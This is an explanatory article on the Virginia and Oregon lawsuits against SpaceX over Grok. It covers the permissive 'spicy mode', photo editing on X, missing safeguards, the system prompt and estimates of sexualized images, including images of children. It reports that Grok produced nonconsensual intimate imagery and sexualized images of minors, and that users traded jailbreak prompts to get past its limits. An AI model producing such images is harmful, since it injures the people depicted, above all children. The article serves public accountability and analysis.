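# The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits against SpaceX over sexual images made with Grok

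## What are the Virginia and Oregon lawsuits against SpaceX?

On November 23, 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon announced separate, coordinated lawsuits against SpaceX, Elon Musk's space and telecommunications company, and the subsidiaries that run its artificial intelligence and social media businesses. Both suits concern Grok, an AI chatbot that can also make and edit pictures. The states' untested allegations are that the companies built and marketed Grok without the protections other AI developers use, that people then used it to make sexual images of real people, including children, and that the companies told the public throughout that the product was safe.

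### The parties and the courts

Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, filed his case in a state court in Richmond, according to the Associated Press report *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, filed in Multnomah County Circuit Court in Portland and asked for a jury trial, according to *Oregon AG Dan Rayfield Sues SpaceX Over Grok AI's Explicit Deepfakes* (Focal News, 2026). Both are Democrats.

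The Oregon Department of Justice, in *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), describes the Virginia case as "separate but similar" and presents Oregon's as part of Rayfield's child-safety programme, the Keeping Kids Safe Initiative. The states announced the suits together, and both hired the firm of a former New Jersey attorney general as outside counsel, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*. The cases are in different courts and under different state laws, so a win in Richmond would not bind the judge in Portland.

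The defendants are companies, with SpaceX as the parent. *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (OPB, 2026) lists X Corp., which runs the social media platform X (formerly Twitter), among those sued. SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, makes Grok. It was called xAI until October 2026, including during most of the events in dispute.

Accounts differ on whether Musk is also a defendant. According to the summary attached to Johnson (2026), *Virginia, Oregon hit SpaceX with fresh lawsuits over Grok-created CSAM*, the states are suing both SpaceX and Musk. Rankin lists only Musk's companies and their subsidiaries, and the Virginia Attorney General's Office announced a case against the company in *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*. Musk is more likely a source of evidence in the complaints than a defendant. Johnson reports that the states cite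 his posts and public statements to show that he knew about the controversy and often embraced it.

### Grok and the images at issue

Musk launched Grok in 2023 and distributes it through X, as Stempel (2026) reported for Reuters. Grok is a generative AI system, which produces new text or pictures in response to users' requests. People can use it inside X or through its own app and website. Its Grok Imagine tool makes and edits images and short videos.

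The states' case is based partly on Grok's connection to X. Grok can post its images on X, which has a worldwide audience, whereas a picture made with a standalone program stays on the user's device until they find somewhere to post it. The states argue that this connection gave users a way to make abusive images and distribute them instantly.

Two terms recur throughout the dispute. Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. It includes both leaked private images and fabricated ones, which an AI tool can make from an ordinary photograph. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual images of children, whether real or AI-generated. This definition does not depend on consent, because a child cannot give it.

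The Virginia Attorney General's Office also refers to "other non-consensual sexualized images", a looser category for pictures that sexualize someone without amounting to NCII. A figure for "sexualized images" in news coverage therefore covers much more than NCII or CSAM, and the three categories carry different legal consequences.

### What the states say the companies did

The states allege that xAI left the usual safeguards out of Grok because a more permissive chatbot could win users from its rivals. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from making or showing forbidden content, such as a filter on what users type or a check on the finished picture. The states say that when Grok launched, other AI companies already knew people would use such tools to make sexual fakes, and most major developers had built their products to refuse. Jones writes in Virginia's complaint that "weak safeguards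 were not a failure but a feature." xAI also advertised a "spicy mode", a Grok Imagine setting that allowed sexualized output.

The lawsuits also cover the companies' public statements. According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), the companies assured consumers that they had tools to stop NCII and CSAM and "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. Jones says those assurances were false. Virginia says the same about X's statements in January 2026, at the height of the public outcry, on new limits on editing pictures of real people.

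Virginia's case depends heavily on this second point. Jones is suing under the Virginia Consumer Protection Act, which forbids businesses to misrepresent their goods and services. Such a law would presumably be harder to use against a company that described its permissive image generator candidly, however much harm the product did. Oregon's suit, brought under the Unlawful Trade Practices Act, is somewhat broader. Johnson reports that Rayfield also accuses SpaceX of hiding known defects and using "unconscionable tactics" to sell and distribute Grok and X.

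Much of the factual material in the complaints was public before either state filed. Rankin notes that both complaints draw heavily on investigative reporting by news outlets. Investigators in Virginia Attorney General Jones's office also tried Grok themselves and found that it moderated images inconsistently, according to Novak Jones (2026), in *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok AI's Child Sexual Abuse Images*. Press reports can support an accusation but may not be enough to prove it at trial. The most important claim, that xAI weakened Grok on purpose to gain users, concerns what people inside the company knew and intended.

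In a statement to the Associated Press, SpaceXSI called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that neither such content nor explicit images of real people made without their consent had any place on X or in Grok. It said it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the image tool, and it wants the people who make such images prosecuted. The two sides agree that the images are intolerable and that some users tried to make them, but disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the company that supplied the tool.

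### What an attorney general's civil suit is

An attorney general is a state's chief law officer. Much of the job is legal work for the state government. The Washington State Attorney General's Office, for instance, describes itself as the state's largest law firm, with every state agency as a client. Attorneys general can also sue companies on the state's behalf, and consumer-protection laws are one of their main tools for doing so.

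Such a suit is civil, not criminal. A prosecutor charges someone with a crime, has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can ask for a prison sentence. Jones and Rayfield are asking for money and court orders. Nobody can go to prison as a result of these two cases, and a win for the states would not convict SpaceX of anything. Some of the coverage blurs this difference, which is easy to do because making CSAM is itself a serious crime. The Record, for example, at one point attributes the states' allegations to "prosecutors".

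People who appear in the images can bring their own cases, and several have. On January 23, 2026, plaintiffs filed a class action in federal court in Northern California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). In a class action, a few people sue for everyone in the same position. Three teenagers from Tennessee filed another in March, according to Barmann's *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (2026). Any damages such plaintiffs win compensate them for what happened to them.

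The states are the plaintiffs in the November suits, so no victim has to come forward and be named, which is a real advantage when the injury is humiliating pictures. But victims do not control the litigation, and much of the money at stake would not go to them. Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation of its Act. This is a civil penalty, which a defendant pays to the state, though Barmann calls it damages. The states also want the surrender of profits made from the conduct and injunctions ordering it to stop. Johnson lists restitution to victims among the requests, and that is the part most likely to reach the people in the pictures.

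The states are relying on a law about honest dealing with customers, which is slightly awkward because the injury often falls on people who were never customers. Jones says the suit seeks justice for the millions of Virginians who have X accounts and who, in his account, believed false promises that their data and images would be safe there. Those people count as misled consumers whether or not anyone ever made a picture of them. Someone who never opened an X account, but whose photograph a stranger gave to Grok, may have suffered far more, even though X never sold that person anything.

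### From the launch of Grok Imagine to the filings

- **2025:** xAI launches Grok Imagine.
- **December 2025:** Grok's image generation and editing features become available to all users, by Virginia's account.
- **Early January 2026:** Sexualized fakes of real people set off an international backlash. Malaysia and Indonesia announce temporary bans, and on January 12 the British communications regulator, Ofcom, opens a formal investigation into X.
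- **Later in January 2026:** California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announces an investigation of xAI. In the same month 35 attorneys general, Virginia's and Oregon's among them, send xAI a joint letter; the Washington State Attorney General's Office lists the signers.
- **January 23, 2026:** Plaintiffs file the class action in federal court in California.
- **March 2026:** The Tennessee teenagers sue. On March 24 the city of Baltimore does too.
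- **October 2026:** xAI takes the name SpaceX Super Intelligence. SpaceX tells investors in a securities filing that Virginia is weighing legal action.
- **November 23, 2026:** Virginia and Oregon announce their suits.

The disclosure to investors, which Stanciuc reports, means that Virginia's suit at least cannot have surprised the company.

### Whether these are the first state lawsuits over Grok

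Novak Jones and Stanciuc both report that Virginia and Oregon were the first states to sue, after several other attorneys general had announced investigations. Nothing earlier contradicts this if "state" is read in its narrow sense. California began investigating ten months before the November filings, but Barmann had seen no update since January. No third state appears to have sued since the filings.

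Baltimore sued over Grok's sexual images eight months before Virginia and Oregon did, filing in Baltimore City Circuit Court under the city's consumer protection ordinance (City of Baltimore, 2026). Its theory is similar to the states'. Baltimore objects that xAI promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people, as Stempel reported at the time. Virginia and Oregon add the authority of a state, with a state statute and a much larger population than a city's.

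Virginia has used this law against a large technology platform before. Jones's predecessor, Jason Miyares, sued TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, under the same Act in Richmond City Circuit Court. TikTok filed a motion to dismiss and a demurrer, an objection that a complaint would fail even if every fact in it were true. The court rejected both in full and let every count go forward, the Virginia Attorney General's Office announced. The ruling shows that a Virginia court will hear a consumer-protection case against a platform of this size. However, the court had not yet decided whether TikTok had misled anyone, and the accusation against SpaceX depends on different facts about a different kind of product.

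## What was Grok's spicy mode, and what do the states say was wrong with its design?

xAI added spicy mode, Grok Imagine's setting for sexualized pictures and videos, in the summer of 2025. According to Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026), it allowed partial adult nudity and sexually suggestive content. xAI's rules prohibited pornography that used a real person's likeness and any sexual content involving minors. Virginia and Oregon allege that xAI deliberately did too little to enforce those prohibitions.

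News coverage often uses "spicy mode" to mean more than the setting itself. Much of the outcry in January 2026 was about a different tool, which edited photographs people had posted on X. Evidence about one tool does not always apply to the other.

### From "spicy questions" to photo editing on X

xAI was using the word "spicy" before Grok could make pictures. From the outset, Virginia alleges, the company advertised the chatbot as willing to take on "spicy questions" that most rival systems turned down, as Rankin reports. That was a promise about text, since Grok could not generate images until August 2024, according to The Verge. 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) presents Grok as a deliberately edgier counterpart to "the more vanilla ChatGPT or Claude."

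Grok Imagine and its spicy setting were available by August 2025. An xAI employee said the tool could "do nudity" and "create realistic videos of humans," according to *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, a letter from the Consumer Federation of America (Winters, 2026). The Verge reports that the spicy video setting made nude fakes of a famous singer that August for a user who had not asked for nudity. On August 15, a coalition of consumer groups called for an investigation.

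At that point, Winters writes, the feature was part of a standalone app that "included friction for using real photos." Designers use "friction" to mean anything that slows a user down, such as an extra confirmation screen. It discourages casual misuse but does not stop a determined person.

Virginia says xAI opened image generation and editing to all users in December 2025. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) describes how a user on X could now reply to someone else's post, tag @grok and ask for a change to the photo. Grok posted the altered picture in the replies, where anyone could see it. Lawfare points out that the original poster also received a notification for each response, so the tool could deliver the harassment as well as make the image.

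Some sources say the problem began before December. Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group that rates technology products, found that people had used the @grok account to make sexual fakes since the summer of 2025. Baltimore's lawsuit begins its account in August and also cites the November release of Grok 4.1, which expanded image generation and editing, according to StateScoop. These accounts can all be right if some users had the ability early and the December release gave it to everybody. The earlier date would help the states because it would mean xAI had months of public misuse to learn from before it widened access.

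### Which tool each state blames for what

Stanciuc writes that, according to the states, spicy mode let users turn an existing photo of a person into a sexual image or video. Silverman reports a narrower description from Oregon, in which the mode turned AI-generated images into sexualized video clips. The Virginia Attorney General's Office says a single existing photograph was enough to make a realistic fake, but it attributes that ability to Grok as a whole.

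The difference matters because an AI-generated picture doesn't have to show a real person. A suggestive video of an invented adult would break neither of xAI's main prohibitions, while a sexual image made from a stranger's photograph is NCII. But a generated picture can also have a real person's face, as the fakes of the singer did, so the spicy setting could produce NCII even if no one uploaded a photo.

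The allegations that Rankin and Silverman report from the two complaints divide up roughly like this:

| Tool | What it did | What Virginia ties to it | What Oregon ties to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spicy setting in Grok Imagine | Made sexualized pictures and video clips | A marketing push for a mode "built to produce nudity" | Sexualized clips from AI-generated images, and an effort to set Grok apart from competitors |
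| Photo editing on X | Altered pictures in other people's posts | A flood of sexualized content on X, mostly of women | The risk that altered photos would quickly reach a very large audience |
| Standalone app and website | Made and edited images outside X | NCII that users could still make after X announced new limits in January 2026 | A further way to reach Grok, with no separate harm singled out |

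Virginia cites the standalone app and website mainly as evidence of deception. It argues that X's January announcement misled the public because users could still make such images on them.

The image counts in both complaints, by contrast, cover pictures that Grok posted publicly on X, so they provide little evidence of how many images people made privately on the app or the website.

### The safeguards Oregon says were missing

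Oregon alleges that Grok lacked protections the state calls industry standard. Silverman lists them as adequate red-teaming before release, filtering of prompts and outputs, independent third-party evaluation, and effective monitoring of how users got past restrictions.

In **red-teaming**, testers act as hostile users before a release and try to make the product do what it should refuse to do. When they succeed, developers change the system and have it tested again. According to The Record, users discovered in December 2025 how easily they could turn one photograph into a nude image. If it was that easy, a modest round of testing should have found the problem before the public did. Kerry Smith, chief executive of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that identifies CSAM online, told reporters in January that developers must test AI products rigorously before sale to make sure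 they cannot generate such material. Creating CSAM is illegal, however, so testers cannot try to generate it. Developers presumably have to test with requests about adults and draw conclusions from those.

**Prompt and output filtering** checks a request before the model makes a picture, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Belanger, in *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, interviewed Alex Georges, whose company AetherLab helps firms put safeguards on generative AI. Georges said a system needs both checks because associations the model learned from its training images can turn an innocent request into an unacceptable picture. He advised using separate models for the checks because the image generator's own learned biases cause some of the failures.

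SpaceXSI says it has such a system. On the day of the lawsuits, it told Newsweek that "sophisticated classifiers" screen every prompt before Grok makes an image and check every output afterwards. The statement is in the present tense, so it does not show what was running in December 2025, the period the states care about most.

**Independent evaluation** is testing by people who do not work for the developer and do not depend on the launch going ahead. A January 2026 risk assessment by Common Sense Media found that Grok produced harmful content even with its "Kids Mode" switched on. AetherLab, which has never worked with xAI, tested Grok on its own initiative and obtained what Georges called "really bad content." An evaluation protects the public best when the developer can still delay or change the product, but Common Sense Media's came after the December release.

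After launch, a developer has to **monitor for jailbreaks**, which are prompts users share to get a model past its limits, and close the gaps. Virginia also alleges that users openly traded such prompts and that Musk's companies failed to deal with them promptly. Experts told The Verge that xAI took a "whack-a-mole approach," fixing problems as they appeared when it should have designed for safety from the start.

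Oregon's allegation depends a good deal on the words "adequate" and "effective." Even if xAI can show that it ran some tests and blocked some requests, the state could still argue that this work fell well short of what other developers did.

### What other image generators did

Virginia contrasts xAI with most major developers, which it says banned sexualized images altogether to avoid nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII). A tool that allows some nudity has to judge correctly every time whether the person in a picture is real and whether someone who looks like an adult is under 18. A full ban avoids those judgments, so xAI's choice to allow sexual content made good filters more important.

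Other reporting is consistent with Virginia's position. PPC Land says Google and Meta have historically kept strict filtering systems with several layers. Heise's *Media report*, a summary of a Washington Post investigation, says the largest AI companies typically have strict rules on making or editing images. It also reports that, according to insiders, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other competitors employed several dozen in the same area.

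Still, "industry standard" may be an overstatement. Georges told Belanger that there were no industry norms, and called the United States a "Wild West" because of gaps in regulation. He also acknowledged that Grok was not the only chatbot to sexualize real people without their consent. In their joint letter to xAI in January, the attorneys general also recognized that other AI platforms had such problems but said Grok "merits special attention," according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*.

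These accounts don't include a direct comparison. Georges said it would be a "massive difference" if Grok were 30 percent vulnerable to attacks of this kind and another provider 1 percent, but he offered those numbers as an illustration and had not measured them. The states' argument would be stronger with a test that put the same requests to Grok and its main competitors as they stood in December 2025. The evidence so far supports the claim that Grok was less restrictive than its best-known rivals, but it is unclear by how much.

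### The instructions xAI gave Grok

Virginia also relies on Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. xAI began publishing the prompt in 2025 after an unauthorized change made the chatbot post about "white genocide" unprompted. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* lists xAI and Anthropic among the few major developers it checked that had made their system prompts public.

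According to Virginia's complaint, the published materials told Grok to "assume good intent," said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean a person is underage, and placed few restrictions on sexual content. Belanger found the quoted wording in January 2026 on xAI's public GitHub page, where the company had last updated its safety guidelines two months earlier. *Safety Instructions* (pre63, 2025), a copy that a GitHub user posted by December, also contains it.

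The full text is less one-sided than the extracts. A list of disallowed activities begins with "creating or distributing child sexual abuse material, including any fictional depictions." The line about "teenage" is an example under a general instruction not to make worst-case assumptions without evidence. The example next to it concerns AI-generated invoices, which "are not necessarily fraudulent." In that context, the line looks like an attempt to stop Grok from refusing harmless requests, since eighteen- and nineteen-year-olds are teenagers and many people call grown women girls.

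That explanation works better for a conversation than for an image generator. A chatbot that answers a question about teenagers too generously may well do no harm, but an image tool that guesses wrong about age may produce CSAM. Grok's instructions also placed "no restrictions" on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes, so a model following them had to rely on its reading of age and intent to separate permitted material from criminal material. Georges told Belanger that asking for "clear intent" means nothing to a chatbot in practice. He said someone who wanted to seem safe while "allowing a lot under the hood" would write a policy much like this one. Georges sells the kind of protection he was recommending, and he said he was making assumptions about how xAI's checks worked.

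Virginia may also have to prove that these instructions applied to the pictures at issue. The copy from pre63 is for Grok 4 and describes that model as available only to paying subscribers, whereas the December image tools were open to everyone. A system prompt guides the language model that reads a request, and a company can run separate filters that do not appear in it. The published prompts also did not always match the ones in use. In July 2025 the software developer Simon Willison noticed that xAI had blamed antisemitic output from Grok on a line that was missing from its published history. He called the company's manual publishing process "clearly not adequate for the job." Internal records could show which prompt Grok was running in December and whether it affected image editing.

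### The alleged commercial motive

Virginia's complaint describes Grok as a "lagging product" and alleges that Musk and his colleagues "saw a market opportunity for more profits," according to The Record. The state alleges that Musk led a decision to build a strategy on sexual content because it would set Grok apart, at a time when competitors were growing worried about such material. Oregon similarly alleges that the spicy setting was part of a broader effort to distinguish Grok and attract users.

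X made that effort easier. Oregon cites SpaceX filings that put the combined audience of X and Grok at about 550 million monthly users in the year to March 31, 2026, of whom roughly 117 million, or about one in five, had used Grok's AI features. Any of the others could use the tool by replying to a post, which made it an easy introduction to Grok, whatever they asked it to make.

The best evidence of motive comes from former employees. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* drew on interviews with more than half a dozen people who had worked at X or xAI. Two of them said Musk had repeatedly championed a new measure in meetings, "user active seconds," which tracked how long people talked to the chatbot. The newspaper reported that, as part of this push, xAI released sexualized AI companions, rolled back its guardrails on sexual material and ignored internal warnings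 about the legal and ethical risks. The Independent, citing the same investigation, reports that some employees had to sign a waiver saying they were willing to work with sexual and disturbing content. Heise reports that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities.

Those articles all rest on one investigation, so they should count as one body of evidence. Some separate support comes from two other former employees who spoke to The Verge about Grok's focus on sexual content. One of them said "there is zero safety whatsoever in the company," according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. The same person said Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model. Opposing censorship is a different motive from profit. A company could loosen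 its chatbot out of conviction, for growth, or both, and the states' account would need adjusting if conviction was the main motive.

### Was it deliberate?

Virginia's statement that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature" combines a claim that is easy to prove with one that is much harder. xAI plainly meant Grok to make sexual content for adults, because it named a setting after that content and advertised it. This does not prove that the company also meant to leave real people and children unprotected. According to Kelley Drye, the attorneys general's January letter used the phrase "a feature, not a bug" for the explicit content that xAI had designed into its models. By November, Rayfield was using it for what the Oregon Department of Justice called "the lack of needed safety measures," which is a more serious accusation.

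Some of the evidence for that accusation is weak. The Record presents the company's boast that Grok had a "rebellious streak" as a sign that executives were fully aware of what people could do with the tool. But a slogan about Grok's attitude shows very little about what anyone knew of CSAM, and the "spicy questions" line dates from before Grok could make images.

Other facts fit carelessness just as well as a plan. A company might have a safety team of two or three people because it wanted weak protections, or because it was rushing and did not think about them. The account of Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, also fits both explanations. He says he complained repeatedly that the company was failing to prioritize safety. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to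 give its leaders a presentation on the subject. His complaint, Sanford Heisler's *Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), alleges whistleblower retaliation and wrongful termination. If he is right, managers heard his concerns and did not want to hear more. That would show that they neglected safety in general, but not that anyone chose to let people undress strangers in photographs.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who studies AI-generated abuse material, told PBS in *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that effective safeguards are really difficult to build and that users find creative ways around them even when a platform acts in good faith. This is a fair answer to the charge that some abusive images got through, but a weaker one to the charge that straightforward requests worked in December.

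The internal warnings make it harder to blame carelessness, because a company that releases a product after its own staff have described the risk has made some kind of decision. The Washington Post's report that xAI rolled back existing guardrails, if accurate, is stronger evidence of a deliberate choice, because somebody has to decide to remove a protection. Even then, managers might have believed that the remaining filters would be enough.

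The move from the standalone app to X may be the best place to look for an answer. Winters's account implies that xAI had considered photographs of real people in August, since it made them harder to use, and that by the end of the year a public account was editing them on command. Perhaps someone at xAI decided that the extra steps would drive users away, or perhaps a different team built the X version and didn't carry over the protections. Launch records and messages from those months should show which happened, and the states can demand them if the companies' first attempts to have the cases dismissed fail.

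## How many sexual images did Grok make, and how reliable are the counts?

Grok posted about 3 million sexualized images on X between December 29, 2025 and January 8, 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Both complaints cite these estimates, which are a reasonable guide to the amount of sexualized material Grok posted in those eleven days. But nobody has counted how many of the images were nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) or child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the two categories that matter most in the lawsuits.

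The figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The center researches online hate and disinformation, and *Saturday Rewind* (Klasfeld, 2026) describes it as an advocacy group. Musk sued the center in 2023 over an earlier study of hate speech on X. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that a court dismissed the case and that an appeal was pending in January 2026. Other researchers, including Conger, Freedman and Thompson of The New York Times, made their own counts at about the same time, which helps given the center's history with Musk.

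### How the center made its estimate

Researchers at the center took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted on X. They sorted the sample with an AI model, which Red Hot Cyber identifies as OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The model marked 12,995 images as sexualized, or 65 percent. Each image in the sample stands for about 231 on X, so the estimated total is 3,002,712 sexualized images.

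To count as sexualized, an image had to look like a photograph and meet at least one of these tests:

- It showed a person in a sexual position, angle or situation.
- It showed a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing.
- It showed sexual fluids.

The clothing test is broad enough to include an ordinary picture of an adult in a swimsuit. The center's table gives a single total for everything from beachwear to explicit scenes.

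To count images of children, researchers also checked the images that the AI-assisted process had picked out and kept those in which the person was clearly under 18. They found 101, or 0.5 percent of the sample, which scales up to 23,338 images. Red Hot Cyber reports a separate estimate of about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children, which the main figure leaves out.

Three million images in 11 days works out at about 190 a minute, and the figure for children at one image every 41 seconds. Some coverage gets the period wrong. The Record, for example, says Grok posted the images in "just eight days," which would mean about 260 a minute, more than a third too high. Oregon's complaint gives the right dates, according to Silverman.

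### How far off the estimates could be

The figure for children has the larger sampling error because it depends on only 101 pictures. The number of rare items in a random sample typically varies by about its square root, which here is 10. The usual 95 percent margin is about twice that, or 20 pictures either way. If the researchers judged every age correctly, the true total was probably between 19,000 and 28,000. Any mistakes probably made the count too low, because the researchers left out teenagers who might have been 18 or older and never checked pictures that the software had missed.

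Sampling error barely affects the larger figure of 3 million sexualized images. The sample included nearly 13,000 such images, so the margin of error is about 30,000, or 1 percent.

Mistakes by the AI model could matter more. The center gives the model an F1 score of 95 percent, which combines precision, the share of flagged images that really were sexualized, with recall, the share of sexualized images that the model found. If false alarms and misses were about equal, they would cancel out, leaving the total at about 3 million. The true total would be about 2.7 million if every mistake was a false alarm, and about 3.3 million if every mistake was a miss.

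The count probably depends most on how "sexual image" is defined. A researcher who left out ordinary swimwear would get a lower total from the same pictures, though the published figures don't show how much lower.

### Why 3 million is not a count of NCII

The center did not collect users' requests or the photographs they started from, so it could not tell how many images showed real people, how many of those people had agreed, or how many of the original pictures were already sexual. A picture of an invented woman in a bikini counts toward the 3 million even though it isn't NCII.

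Many of the images showed real people. Conger and colleagues found influencers, musicians and actresses among the women, along with others who seemed to be ordinary X users. One woman replied to a sexualized picture of herself, "I didn't give you my permission." These examples don't establish what percentage of the images showed real people.

The AI-detection company Copyleaks did try to count nonconsensual images. According to Indicator, it found roughly one a minute in the stream of pictures it was watching on December 31, an estimate it called "conservative." That is far below the center's average of 190 a minute, partly because Copyleaks was counting a narrower category. The stream may also have contained only some of Grok's pictures. Another analysis, reported by Bloomberg, found up to 6,700 sexualized images an hour over one day in late December, according to *Undressed Images Spur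 Regulators*. That is up to about 112 a minute, which is closer to the center's average.

The 23,000 figure isn't a count of CSAM either. The center's researchers took steps to avoid viewing illegal material, and their definition includes images of children in swimwear, which may or may not be illegal. Musk has denied knowing of "any naked underage images" (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*). This doesn't contradict the center's estimate, since "sexualized" covers much more than "naked."

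### Why the New York Times found a smaller share

Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31 to January 8. They took that total from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X. They ran 525,000 of the images, from January 1 to 7, through two AI models, one to identify images of women and the other to identify sexual images. They then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualized images of women.

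The two totals for all images agree well. The center started two days earlier and counted about 200,000 more pictures, which is plausible because the Times found 311,762 in the nine days before December 31. Over the next nine days, the number was about fourteen times as high. Conger and colleagues date this surge to December 31, when Musk shared Grok-made pictures, including one of himself in a bikini.

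Much of the gap between 41 and 65 percent comes from whom each group counted. The Times counted only women, while the center also counted men and children. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined a sample of about 20,000 Grok images from December 25 to January 1 and found that 53 percent contained people in minimal attire, and that 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. If the center's sexual images had the same mix, sexual images of women would make up about 53 percent of its sample, which would explain about half the gap.

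The rest could come from stricter standards at the Times, which called its estimate conservative. Its article links to OpenAI's moderation tool. If the reporters used that tool to identify sexual images, it may well not have flagged ordinary swimsuit pictures that the center counted. The small difference in dates probably had little effect, since about 95 percent of the center's images came from the nine days that the Times counted.

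Bouchaud's results also support the Times figure, since they imply that about 43 percent of Grok's images showed women in minimal attire. Bouchaud reports that 2 percent of images showed people who looked 18 or younger, which is four times the center's share for children. But Bouchaud's 2 percent includes 18-year-olds and isn't limited to sexualized images.

The share fell quickly after X began restricting the tool. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), an update to Bouchaud's report, puts it below 10 percent by January 13–14.

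| Source | Dates of the images | What it counted | Share of Grok's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | Photorealistic sexualized images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | January 1 to 7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | January 13 to 14 | People in minimal attire | Below 10% |

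Applying the 65 percent figure to the rest of the year would be wrong. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that a Canadian child-protection group found Grok still generating banned content in September, but that finding does not measure how much it generated.

All four counts also leave out images people made privately. On January 8, the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reported criminal images of children that appeared to come from Grok Imagine. Users of a dark web forum had boasted of making such images with the tool. Grok therefore made more sexual images than the counts from X show, but how many more is unknown.

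Outside researchers may struggle to produce better counts. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organization, AlgorithmWatch, into nonconsensual sexual images on the platform. The company's records of requests and uploaded photographs would be far more useful, because they could show how often someone asked Grok to sexualize a picture of a real person.

### What xAI reported to the CyberTipline

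Oregon also relies on reports to the CyberTipline, the US clearinghouse for suspected child sexual exploitation, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The CyberTipline has taken reports from the public and online companies since 1998, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. US law requires the companies to report suspected cases.

xAI sent more than 135,000 reports in 2025. Oregon's complaint says fewer than 13,500 were initially actionable, because the others lacked information that investigators needed. That matches the data NCMEC gave Congress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) puts the share that was unusable at first above 90 percent and blames "limited user information."

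xAI later fixed many of these reports, though accounts of how that happened differ. By the committee's account, NCMEC met xAI's staff about the problem in 2025 and then had to take it to X Corp., after which xAI resubmitted all its past reports with more detail. Fernández (2026), xAI's head of government affairs for the Americas, described a smoother process in a letter to the committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley. He wrote that xAI "promptly arranged a live meeting" and had resubmitted reports for 28,255 users by January 10, 2026. In August, NCMEC told Grassley that xAI's reporting had improved, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

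The 13,500 figure is therefore good evidence that xAI was bad at reporting suspects in 2025, but weak evidence of how much abusive material Grok made. A report with no name or location could still concern a real crime.

EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) explains that CyberTipline totals count tips, not separate victims or images, and that many tips don't establish what part AI played. The larger figure therefore doesn't mean that Grok made 135,000 abusive images. Automated systems can also be badly wrong. Amazon's AI division sent about 1.1 million reports in 2025, and company staff who reviewed them found that 99.6 percent were false positives.

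Across all companies, NCMEC received more than 30,000 reports in 2025 of users trying to create AI-generated CSAM by uploading a file and typing a request. Safeguards presumably blocked some of these attempts, so some of the reports may not correspond to an image.

The reports may be more useful to Oregon as evidence of what xAI knew. The state cites them to argue that the companies knew of potentially exploitative content before the public outcry. A company that sent 135,000 reports in a year would struggle to claim it had never considered the risk, even if many of the reports turn out to involve something other than images Grok made.

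### Why reports nearly doubled in January

Oregon says xAI and X Corp. together sent 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, an increase of 88 percent. The state treats the rise as evidence that Grok's safeguards were inadequate. The timing is consistent with this, because the surge in image-making began in the last days of December and continued into January.

But the totals include X Corp.'s reports, which can concern any content on the social network, whether or not Grok made it. xAI's share of the January total was probably modest. Fernández wrote on April 22 that xAI had sent just over 127,000 reports so far in 2026. Even if xAI had sent all of them in January, X Corp. would have sent about 93,000 that month. If xAI had sent them at a steady rate, its January total would have been about 35,000, or a sixth of the combined figure. Both estimates assume that Fernández's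 number includes resubmitted reports.

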